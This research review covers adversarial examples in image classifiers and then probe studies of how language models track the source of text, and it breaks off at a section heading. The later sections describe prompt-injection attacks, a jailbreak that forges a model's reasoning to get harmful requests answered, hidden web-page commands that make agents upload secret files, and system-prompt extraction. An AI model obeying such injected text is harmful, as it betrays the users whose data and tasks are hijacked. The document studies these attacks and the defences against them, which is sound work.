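A classifier may also rely on a fragile pattern because the pattern is useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With the two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly positive. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

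To show that real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog very slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They trained a new network on many such images and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. The table gives the new network's accuracy when they chose the new labels at random and when they used a fixed rule, such as turning every dog into a cat.

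| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With the fixed rule, everything a person can see in the training images points to the wrong class, so a network that learned only visible features would do worse than guessing. The 43.7% accuracy must come from the tiny alterations, which therefore contain patterns that also occur in real images of cats.

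This explanation differs from ill-conditioning. In an ill-conditioned problem, the forward map makes the signal the analyst wants faint, and an error in the observation looks like that signal after inversion. In the experiment with cats and dogs, the attacker has replaced a dog's faint pattern with a cat's, and the classifier correctly identifies the new pattern, so its answer is wrong only because people judge the image by its visible content.

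Both explanations apply in a simple model that Ilyas and colleagues also study. Images of the two classes are scattered around the averages μ and −μ with covariance matrix Σ, and the most accurate classifier labels an image x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Because it uses the inverse of Σ, it gives large weights to directions in which the images vary little.

Suppose one direction has an average of ±1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1, while another has an average of ±0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The best weights are 1 and 500. The second direction alone identifies the class with an error rate of about three in ten million, but a change of slightly more than 0.05 defeats the classifier on a typical image. If the classifier uses only the first direction, the typical change needed rises to 1, but it is wrong 16% of the time even without an attack. Unlike the tilted boundary,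 this weakness can't be removed without losing accuracy.

Ilyas and colleagues prove that for a given total variance, vulnerability in this model is lowest when Σ has the same variance in every direction, which means a condition number of 1. They also show that robust training replaces each variance σ² with

½σ² + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + ¼σ⁴),

where λ falls as the attacker's budget grows. This amounts to adding between 1/λ and 2/λ to every variance. Adding 0.1 in the example would cut the weight of the fragile direction from 500 to about 0.5 and hardly affect the other. Robust training therefore acts much like Tikhonov regularisation, but on the spread of the data rather than on a forward map.

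Other researchers dispute how much these features explain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful at all. According to Gao and colleagues, it showed that networks trained only on robust features are still very fragile under stronger attacks, so the fragility can't come from the data alone. Ilyas and colleagues themselves note that others have constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit non-robust features.

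### Interference between overlapping features

Superposition may explain how a network can be fragile even when the features it uses are not. If a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be at right angles. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the hidden state as h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction. If the directions have length 1, reading feature j from the hidden state gives

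vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every i other than j.

Interference is the sum of what other features add to a feature's reading. Suppose a feature overlaps with 100 others by 0.1 each. On an ordinary image, few of the others are active, and each one active at strength 1 adds only 0.1 to the reading. An attacker who can change every feature's strength by 0.1 can add 0.1 to the reading by changing the target feature directly, and another 1 by changing the 100 others. Small changes accumulate as they do in the linear account, but here the overlaps determine which changes the attacker should make.

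Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task with a known correct answer. Each input has one group of numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. A linear network compresses the input to m dimensions and then computes a score for each of k classes. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct one.

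The overlaps predict the best attack. To raise class t above class s, an attacker should change the input in proportion to

Wᵀ(w_t − w_s),

where W is the matrix that compresses the input and w_t and w_s are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. With 6 classes in 2 dimensions, the attacks that a gradient search found had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with this prediction. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions it was 0.92, and random directions scored about zero.

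When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the researchers found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts at any size they tried. When they added classes without adding dimensions, robust accuracy (the share of inputs the network still classifies correctly under attack) fell steadily, which shows that compression causes the vulnerability in this task.

The complete success without compression is partly due to the design of the task. A network with a separate direction for each class can compute the exact group sums that define the correct answer, so only a change in the correct answer can change its output. Image classes such as "cat" have no such formula. Heavy compression makes the problem ill-conditioned, and it can also make the answer impossible to recover even in principle. With 6 classes in 2 dimensions, some inputs with different correct answers produce exactly the same hidden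 state. The network is still accurate because ordinary inputs are sparse and rarely cause such collisions.

Shared overlaps may also explain why an attack on one network often works on another. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often different features appeared together in the training data. When strong correlations forced separately trained networks into nearly the same arrangement of directions, 98% of attacks transferred. When the features were uncorrelated, the arrangements varied and only 5% of attacks transferred.

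In tests on real photographs, the researchers put a narrow layer before the final scores of a vision transformer, an image classifier with a design similar to a language model's. They measured how each attack affected the classes other than the original and the target, and compared these effects with the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10.

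Stronger weight decay, a regulariser that penalises large weights, had a similar effect without a narrow layer. It reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. So weight decay may crowd features together, even though it usually limits the growth of errors.

These correlations describe the attacks but don't measure how easily they succeed. The 2-dimensional network was also much less accurate on ordinary images, at 58.7% compared with 89.3%, though the overlaps grew in the same way in another type of network that kept its accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but isn't necessary for it. They add that two equally compressed layers can have entirely different overlaps, and so different weaknesses.

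### Does compressed sensing protect only against chance?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) link this vulnerability to compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. They state that the theory guarantees recovery only under random conditions, not adversarial ones.

This is wrong as a general statement, because the guarantee from the restricted isometry property also covers the worst measurement error within the budget. Randomness usually comes in earlier, when the matrix is chosen.

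But the guarantee doesn't protect a neural network from the attack that Gorton and Lewis describe. Slightly activating 100 features at once breaks the guarantee's assumption that the signal is sparse, rather than adding measurement error.

The network also uses a much simpler decoder than the theorem assumes. It typically takes a weighted sum and cuts off small values, rather than searching among the signals that fit the measurements. And ordinary training doesn't require the learned directions to have the restricted isometry property.

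### Why adversarial training reduces superposition

Gorton and Lewis also tested whether robustness affects superposition. Their small network was trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When they made the features sparser, the network represented more of them per dimension and became more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability when it arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and the average overlap between features was about half as large in a network trained this way.

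The evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct because nobody can count its features exactly. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate each hidden state as a combination of a few learned features. The autoencoders reconstructed the states of adversarially trained networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, but it could also mean that those networks represent less detail.

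Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, leaving fewer features to pack into the same space. To test this on a network of the same design, Elimadi created data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with the strong features 30 times as strong as the weak ones. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

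The set-up made this perfect match likely. The attacker could change each input by a tenth of the average input's length. At the highest sparsity tested, this change is roughly five times the size of an active weak feature, so a network under attack could learn little from those features. The experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by discarding fragile features. Real photographs don't divide so cleanly into strong and weak features, and Elimadi leaves tests on real networks to future work.

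### How robust the best classifiers are

Modern adversarial training uses a stronger attack than the fast gradient sign method. For each training image, it runs the same kind of step-by-step search as the attacks on image reconstruction, usually with ten steps on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that each training step then takes about nine times as much computation.

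RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests the resulting models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's entries with ordinary classifiers in July 2026. The next table shows the most robust model on each benchmark. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range.

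| Benchmark and budget | Accuracy under attack | Same model, no attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10, the most robust model is about 6 points less accurate without an attack than the best ordinary model, and attacks within the 8/255 budget lower its accuracy by another 18 points. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding losses are about 21 and 30 points. Part of the loss without an attack comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average loss without an attack was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 (at 8/255), 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

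The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, and all four in the table use the method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training. Just before each activation function, it replaces values close to their training-set average with that average, which blocks small variations. This is a direct form of regularisation, because it removes faint signals whether they come from an attacker or from the image. The accuracies under attack are upper limits, since a stronger attack within the same budget might fool the models on more images.

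More computing power alone would probably not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on up to 300 million artificial images and reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. From the trend, they predicted that this accuracy would level off near 90%. Even reaching the human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

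The researchers put the human level at about 90% too. In a small study, people looked at images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the best network, and the researchers estimated that about a tenth of all attacked images no longer fit their original labels. The half-distance limit may apply to these images, since a budget of 8/255 can be enough to move a small, blurry picture from one class towards another. The best model still scores about 15 points below people. On the images behind this gap, people can still recognise what the altered picture shows, so the model's lower accuracy can't be due to a lack of information in the pixels.

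## Measuring how language models represent the source of text

In exact arithmetic, a language model's hidden states almost always preserve the role tags, but the injectivity theorem doesn't show whether the model can use them. Studies that use linear probes to look for the source of text seem to conflict. Ye and colleagues conclude that the style of a passage overrides its tag. But *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.92 for telling from hidden states whether a command was an instruction or data. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.93 for telling whether an agent had just read an injected attack. Most of the conflict arises because each group trained its probes to predict something different.

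### Identical text in different role tags

In ordinary conversations, the style of a text correlates with its role tag. User messages tend to contain questions and requests, while a model's reasoning reads like notes to itself. A probe trained on such text could learn the style and ignore the tag. Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking 250 passages of web text and wrapping each in the tags for different roles, such as user, tool output or the model's own reasoning. The words were the same in every version, so the probe could learn the role only from the effect of the tags. They also added filler text so that the probe could not infer the role from position.

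For each token, the probe gives a probability for each role. The researchers accepted a probe only if it worked on new web text and on real conversations, which were not in its training data. In a conversation about growing tomatoes, the probe gave the reasoning written by the model gpt-oss-20b an average reasoning probability of 85%, compared with 3% for the user's text and 5% for the model's answers.

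They then removed all the tags, and the figure for the reasoning hardly changed, at 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, the same text still had a reasoning probability of 85% and a user probability of 2%.

The version closest to an indirect injection puts a user's words inside tool tags. Ye and colleagues tried this with 200 conversations and four models:

| Model | User probability, user tags | User probability, tool tags | Tool probability, tool tags |
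|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The user probability fell by only 3 to 12 points in tool tags. It would have fallen to about zero if the tags determined the outcome.

The probes can't establish Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the boundary between roles doesn't exist in the model's hidden states. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is the tag (1 for user, −1 for tool) plus three times the style, where a style of 1 means the text sounds like a user and 0 means it doesn't. The second is the style alone. On web text with a style of 0, the first number is enough to identify the tag, so a probe trained there doesn't need the second. For a user-style passage in tool tags, the first number is −1 + 3 = 2, so the probe labels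 the passage as user text. But subtracting three times the second number gives −1, the correct tag.

The probe's mistake therefore shows that style and tags affect the same direction in the hidden state, and that style affects it more. The tag might still be readable in some other way, and we would have to test the model's behaviour to find out whether it makes the same mistake.

### Role confusion and successful attacks

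Ye and colleagues tested this with an attack that imitates the model's reasoning. For each of 313 harmful requests, a second language model wrote a passage in the target model's reasoning style that concluded the request was allowed. The researchers added this passage to the user's message. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the plain requests, but with about 60% of the requests that included the passage. Absurd justifications, such as the user having a lucky coin, worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% compared with 63%), so the strength of the argument probably mattered little.

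The attack depended heavily on style. When the second model rewrote each forgery in normal prose but kept its argument, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. In gpt-oss-20b, the forged passages' average reasoning probability fell from 79% to 29%. The average for the model's real reasoning was 68%. In a more detailed breakdown that also started from 61%, changing only the sentence structure reduced the success rate to 26%, and replacing the single phrase "The user" reduced it to 42%.

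The researchers also ranked all 626 original and rewritten forgeries by reasoning probability. The attack succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest-probability group and 90% in the highest. Part of this trend reflects the comparison above, because the rewritten forgeries had both lower probabilities and lower success rates.

A test on agents gives better evidence because the malicious command was always the same. An agent, again running on gpt-oss-20b, had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. Ye and colleagues placed this command in 212 different frames. Some labelled the text as coming from the user, some imitated the chat formats of other models, and some gave no sign of a role. They measured the user probability of the command only, not of the frame. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack's success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user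 probability to 70% in the group with the highest.

Frames that claim to come from the user might work better for other reasons, so the researchers used a regression to control for the role each frame claimed. A user probability 10 percentage points higher was still associated with about 1.8 times the odds of success. This is good evidence that the probe measures something relevant to the attack, but it doesn't prove that role confusion causes the attack to succeed, because changing the frame can also alter other things in the hidden state. None of these attacks was designed to hijack the agent while keeping the user probability low.

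### Position and task type as substitutes for role

For system instructions, position seems to matter more than style. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens from the start. In gpt-oss-20b, the system probability was nearly 100% for the untagged text at the beginning and about 5% for the real system prompt.

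Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, had already found signs of this in models' behaviour, and their experiments suggest how it arises. They first tested a version of GPT-3.5 they had trained to resist prompt injection. The system prompt told the model to refuse certain requests, and the researchers added a sentence telling it to ignore those limits, either to the user's message or to the system prompt. The sentence has authority only in the system prompt, so a model that keeps track of roles should treat the two cases differently. The trained model refused 99.8% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system prompt. Before the training, the figures were 100% and 74%. The training had apparently taught the model to react to the sentence wherever it appeared.

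Attack examples can teach a model to recognise attacks instead of roles, so Wang and colleagues next trained Llama-3-8B only on harmless examples. In each one, the user's text could be read as either an instruction or material for the system prompt's task. For example, the system prompt might ask the model to sort questions by type, and the user's message might be a question that the model should sort, not answer.

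The model learned to use the type of task instead of the role. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its output hardly changed. After they added swapped examples to the training data, the model resisted 96% of the attempts to extract the system prompt in one collection of attacks, up from 33%.

The retrained model had another shortcut, treating whatever came first as the system's instruction. In a simple password-checking task, it ignored the user's competing instruction every time. When the researchers put a few general sentences before the main instruction, it ignored the user's instruction less than half the time. Meaningless tokens had a similar effect, so the sentences' meaning was not the main cause. Leaving the text unchanged and altering only the position numbers that the model receives with the tokens also had a similar effect.

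As a remedy, Wang and colleagues then trained the models with a gap of several hundred between the last position number in the system prompt and the first in the user's message, which gives every token a clearer sign of its role. Without the swapped examples, this raised resistance to the same extraction attacks from 33% to 62% for Llama and from 70% to 92% for Gemma-2-9B. Resistance to attempts to hijack the task improved less, from 33% to 37% for Llama and from 37% to 50% for Gemma. All of these attacks came from existing collections, so the results don't show how well the method would work against an attacker who knew about it.

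The role tags were present throughout these experiments, so the models had the information they needed. But the training examples also let them succeed by relying on an easier signal.

### Telling instructions from data

Yu and colleagues wanted to know whether the user had authorised a command, which the role tag doesn't always show. A user might write "Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76" or "Summarize this note: Calculate 24 plus 76." The calculation is in a user message both times, but it is an instruction in the first and data in the second.

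The researchers made 1,440 prompts by combining 60 commands with different wordings of the surrounding request, with and without quotation marks. They trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token before the model acts. In the strictest test, they reversed the link between quotation marks and roles, so a probe that had relied on the marks would fail. The probe's AUROC was 0.924 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 for Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier that used only seven surface features, such as length, position and punctuation, scored 0.508.

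Those seven features don't include the words themselves, and words like "execute" and "summarize" reveal the answer. The probe also worked on wordings left out of its training, with AUROCs of 0.951 and 0.943, so it wasn't just memorising particular words. But the user always stated plainly what to do with the command, and nobody tried to disguise the request. The result shows that the models register an honest request, which is easier than recognising a deceptive one.

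To find out whether the model uses this information, Yu and colleagues edited the hidden states. They first calculated a role direction d, the difference between the average states for instructions and for data, scaled to length 1. They then took pairs of prompts in which one called for a weather tool and the other for a calculator. If h is the hidden state for one prompt and h′ is the state for the other, replacing h with

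h + (d · (h′ − h)) d

copies only the part of h′ that lies along the role direction. The table shows how often different replacements made Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, switch to the other tool.

| Layer | Whole state | Only the role direction | Everything except the role direction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8, 12 and 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

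A probe could read the role in earlier layers, but editing along the role direction changed the choice of tool only from layer 18 onward. Replacing the whole state in the earlier layers also had no effect, so the delay isn't specific to role information. The later layers can probably still get the original request from other tokens, which the edit left unchanged.

The large effect in the later layers is also puzzling. Both prompts in each pair are authorised instructions, and they differ only in the tool they require. If the direction carried only the role, copying it between them should make little difference, so by layer 18 it probably also carries information about what the model will do. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures how sensitive the model is to this direction, not the effect of changing the role alone.

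The role direction did little to stop real injections. The researchers tested it against 240 attacks in a simulated Slack workspace from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks. Pushing the hidden states back along the role direction reduced the attack success rate only from 34.6% to 33.8%, a difference of two attacks. Using a new direction, calculated from the difference between hijacked and unaffected runs in the same workspace, reduced the rate to 21.2%.

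Even a direction that works well in one setting may fail in others. One that Yu and colleagues learned from tool outputs reduced the attack success rate from 85.2% to 15.4% in similar tests, but did almost nothing against attacks through Slack or the agent's stored memory. The role was still readable across these settings, and the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.972 to 0.958 after the researchers removed the information that identified the setting. A direction that varies with the role is enough for a probe, but editing that direction won't change the agent's action unless later layers use it to choose one.

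Most of the attacks in this study were not designed to get around the edits. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B with attacks that were, editing along a fixed direction did not lower the attack success rate, which went from 26.3% to 27.4%.

### Detecting exposure to an attack

Dong and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injected attack, regardless of whether the agent obeyed it. They recorded agents working through AgentDojo tasks and took the hidden state near the point where the model starts its response. They trained on eight combinations of task area, attack and system prompt, then tested on 16 combinations in which all three were new. Across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. These figures are probably a little high, because they reported whichever layer did best on the test data.

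Most of this signal may come from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Two models that had not yet been trained as assistants had AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945.

The researchers then tested two of the agents against a stronger attack, in which another language model repeatedly rewrote the injected text. They kept 500 runs per model in which the rewritten attack hijacked the agent. Without retraining, the probes identified exposure with an AUROC of 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma-4-31B. The agents therefore obeyed the attacks even though exposure was clearly detectable from their hidden states.

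But the search rewarded only success against the agent, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it didn't directly target the probe. The high scores therefore show that successful attacks on these agents aren't automatically hard to detect, but not how the probe would perform if an attacker tried to fool both the agent and the probe.

In another test, the researchers added a sentence telling the model not to encode any awareness of its exposure to injection. The AUROCs were 1.000 and 0.956. This is a weak test of concealment because an odd sentence about injection may make the attack easier to detect.

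### Shortcuts in the probes themselves

A probe can also learn a shortcut. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts were enough to score 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard evaluation of such probes, without any hidden states. Ordinary probes flagged 92% to 98% of harmless text formatted like an injection. Adding such harmless examples to the training data reduced the false alarms to between 3% and 16% in applications the probes had seen during training.

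*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a similar warning (AUC is another name for AUROC). A probe almost perfectly detected injections that were visible on an agent's screen, but it may have been detecting only the presence of extra text. For two other types of injection, the AUROC was only 0.705 and 0.771. The experiment was small, with 80 runs in total.

Dong and colleagues respond that the gap between training and test scores shrank as they used more training data. The Qwen3-8B probe also reached 0.965 on two other sets of agent tasks. Both results make it unlikely that the probe had just memorised features of particular AgentDojo tasks. But these checks would miss a shortcut that exists in all the test sets, such as attacks making tool results longer. Comparing each attack with harmless text of the same length and format would be a better test.

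### Using the probe to trigger a defence

An agent can obey an attack even when its hidden states reveal it. To investigate why, Dong and colleagues took 634 turns in which the probe had correctly detected an injection in Qwen3-8B, and used another language model to classify the agent's written reasoning. In 31% of the turns, the reasoning didn't consider the risk. In 47%, it mentioned the risk, but the agent's next action was not a successful defence. Only 22% combined a clear decision to resist with a safe action.

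Their defence therefore makes the agent reason about the injection before it acts. When the probe's score exceeds 0.5, the software begins the model's reasoning with a short passage stating that it has just seen untrusted content, must not carry out any task in it and should return to the user's request. The defence stays on for the next three turns. The table compares it with inserting the passage on every turn and with adding a simple safety reminder to every tool result. Each cell gives the attack success rate on the hardest AgentDojo settings, followed by the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

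| Model | No defence | Reminder in tool results | Reasoning step every turn | Reasoning step triggered by probe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% / 65.6% | 18.2% / 68.0% | 3.6% / 54.3% | 2.9% / 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% / 50.7% | 8.5% / 47.9% | 2.3% / 29.2% | 3.2% / 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% / 93.8% | 7.6% / 90.7% | 2.7% / 82.6% | 3.0% / 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% / 92.4% | 0.1% / 89.0% | 0.0% / 82.4% | 0.0% / 89.7% |
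| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% / 70.6% | 15.0% / 66.3% | 7.0% / 56.0% | 7.0% / 66.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% / 91.4% | 0.0% / 93.5% | 0.0% / 91.1% | 0.0% / 91.8% |

The drop from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B is weak evidence that the probe is useful, because the simple reminder did almost as well. The reasoning step has a clearer advantage on Qwen3-8B and GPT-oss-20B. Triggering it with the probe stops about as many attacks as using it every turn and lets the agent complete more ordinary tasks.

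The defence still fails when the model's actions don't follow from its reasoning. In one case, the model correctly worked out which restaurant to recommend to the user, then sent the email the attacker had asked for.

These attacks were not designed to defeat the defence. An attacker who kept the probe's score below 0.5 would prevent the reasoning step from starting.

### Three different labels

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an email that contains a hidden command written in the style of a user. The correct label for the command is "tool" under Ye and colleagues' definition, because of the tags around it. It is "data" under Yu and colleagues' definition, because the user asked only for a summary, and "attack present" under Dong and colleagues' definition.

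| Study | What the probe predicts | Where it takes the hidden state | Target of the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | The role tag around the text | Every token of the text | The model or agent |
| Yu and colleagues | Whether the user authorised the command | Last token before the model acts | The agent, with some attacks designed to get around the edits |
| Dong and colleagues | Whether the latest tool result contains an attack | Near the start of the model's response | The agent |

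Probes may predict one label less accurately than another, even in the same data. When Dong and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3-8B to predict whether the attack would eventually succeed, its AUROC was at most 0.891, compared with 0.976 for exposure on the hardest test.

The same feature of the text may help one probe and mislead another. A command that sounds like it came from a user is likely to fool a probe for role tags. But such a command is unusual inside a tool result, so it could be easier to detect as an attack. Dong and colleagues found some support for this when they compared their probes' scores with the models' answers about 128 possible explanations. For two of the Qwen models, the best match was the explanation that a tool output contained an instruction about how to respond.

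Ye and colleagues suggest using this mismatch for detection. The surrounding software has access to each passage's real role tag, so it could flag a passage when the probe assigns it a different role. They leave this to future work.

No AUROC of 0.9 or more came from a test in which an attacker searched for text that the probe would miss. The closest test added a sentence telling the model not to encode its exposure, but the researchers did not tune that sentence against the probe. The scores show that the information is often present and easy to read, but not that a detector based on it would be robust to attack.

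### Pasted text without a marker

All of these experiments gave the model some indication of the source. Someone who pastes text into a chat box and then types a comment below it may give none. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) studied this situation in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, using 300 editing tasks and no attacker. Each message contained an editing request, the text to edit and, on the next line, a casual remark from the user. They counted an error whenever the remark's content appeared in the edited text.

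All 20 models made this mistake. OLMo-2-32B made it most often, in 66.7% of its edits, and Llama-3.1-8B least often, in 7.7%. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro made a user's remark about having barely slept part of a technical question, beginning one sentence with "After a sleepless night". Leaving a blank line before the remark did not significantly reduce the errors in any model.

As with role tags, the models seem to have relied on how well the words fitted the surrounding text. When the researchers replaced the casual remark with one that suited the pasted text, such as a code comment after a piece of code, the error rate rose significantly in 17 of the models. For Claude Opus 4.8, it rose from 0% to 81% on code. The new remarks also had different meanings, so the change in style may not be the only reason for the increase.

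Some of these errors are unavoidable. A user who pasted the email and the remark together could send exactly the same message as one who pasted the email and then typed the remark. The two users want different results, but the model receives identical input, so the source of the remark cannot be recovered even in principle, and the model can only estimate which case is more likely.

Markers around the pasted text remove this ambiguity, and they significantly reduced errors in 19 of the 20 models. The error rate fell from 19.0% to 2.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32.0% to 11.7% for GPT-5.6-sol. When Panthi and colleagues also told the models to leave out anything outside the markers, they detected no errors in ten models, though their scoring may have missed some paraphrases. With this added instruction, however, Claude Opus 4.8 returned invalid Python code in 16 of 50 tasks, compared with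 none when it had only the markers. The errors that remain with markers can't be due to missing information, because the input shows exactly where the pasted text ends.

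## Working out why a separation fails under attack

An agent sometimes obeys a command in a web page even though the page is correctly tagged. In that case, the input identified the command's source, so the failure occurred somewhere between the input and the action. If ill-conditioning is the cause, the hidden state still contains information about the tag, but the signal is too weak to rely on.

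### A tag and a style that nearly coincide

Suppose that a hidden state depends on only two things. One is the tag t, which is 1 for the user and −1 for a tool. The other is the style s, which is 0 for text that sounds nothing like a user and rises as the text sounds more like one. The state is

h = t·u + s·v

where u and v are directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.98, so the angle between them is only about 11 degrees.

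A reader that takes the component of h along u gets t + 0.98s. Plain tool output, with s = 0, gives −1, which is correct. But the attacker sets s, and a passage with s = 2 gives −1 + 1.96 = 0.96. This has the wrong sign and is almost the value that a real user message gives when s = 0.

The tag is still recoverable. The reader can remove everything along v so that style no longer matters, but this also removes most of u. The part of u at right angles to v has length √(1 − 0.98²), or about 0.2, so the tag survives at about a fifth of its strength. Multiplying by five restores it but also makes errors in the same direction five times larger. A stray change of 0.2 in the hidden state can now flip the answer, whereas it would take a change of 1 if u and v were at right angles.

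Only this last difficulty is ill-conditioning. If the cosine were 0.6, reading along u would still give the wrong sign, because −1 + 1.2 = 0.2. But removing v would leave 80% of the tag's strength, and other errors would grow by only a quarter. So when style flips the sign of the reading, the reader may be using the wrong direction. To diagnose ill-conditioning, we need to know how much of the tag is left after removing everything the attacker controls.

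The sum t + 0.98s has the same form as the interference that Stevinson and colleagues describe in image classifiers, but it doesn't require superposition. Two directions can be nearly parallel even in a layer with thousands of unused dimensions.

### A claim that could be false

For real text, the claim involves two distances between hidden states:

- The gap is the smallest distance between any passage a user might write, in user tags, and any passage the attacker could write, in tool tags.
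- The reach is the largest distance between two passages the attacker could write, both in tool tags.

If styles in the example run from 0 to 2, the reach is 2. The gap is about 0.4, which is the distance between a user passage with s = 0 and an attacker's passage with s = 1.96. A reader has to respond to a difference of 0.4 while ignoring differences five times as large.

According to the ill-conditioning account of prompt injection, the ratio of reach to gap is large in the states from which the model chooses its action, and attacks succeed because of it. The account is wrong if the ratio is small, or if the ratio is large but attacks would succeed just as often after someone widened the gap.

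### Missing and unused information

One rival explanation is that the hidden state doesn't contain the source at all. Pant and colleagues state a version of this idea in which an attacker with a fixed amount of computing power writes passages of n tokens, choosing them so that their states are as hard as possible to tell from trusted ones. They expect the total variation distance between the two sets of states to shrink as the attacker's computing power grows, but they don't prove it. With exact arithmetic and tags that nobody can forge, the distance almost certainly stays at 1 however much computing power the attacker has.

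Where information really is missing, no reader can recover it and no amount of training helps, but a new marker does.

Another possibility is that the information is clear in the hidden state but doesn't govern what the model does. A detector reading the hidden state would then remain correct even when the attack succeeds. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MechAudit-40* with 40 attack methods and five open models. Their detector caught 81.1% of attacks by methods left out of its training, with false alarms on 0.70% of harmless runs. It detected whether a model had been exposed to an attack, which they found to be decoupled from whether the attack achieved its goal. None of the attackers was trying to evade the detector.

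*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) gives a geometric version of this explanation for a property other than role. Two directions in the hidden state each distinguished fake cases from real ones almost perfectly. Their cosines with the direction used to change the model's behaviour were 0.12 and −0.06, so both were nearly at right angles to it.

A detector nearly at right angles to the direction that matters does not by itself show that the model doesn't use the signal, because an ill-conditioned problem can produce the same angle. In the example with tag and style, the reader that cancels style works along a direction whose cosine with u is only 0.2, even though the tag moves the state exactly along u. Telling the two explanations apart requires an experiment that changes the signal.

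### Too few examples, or examples that reward a shortcut

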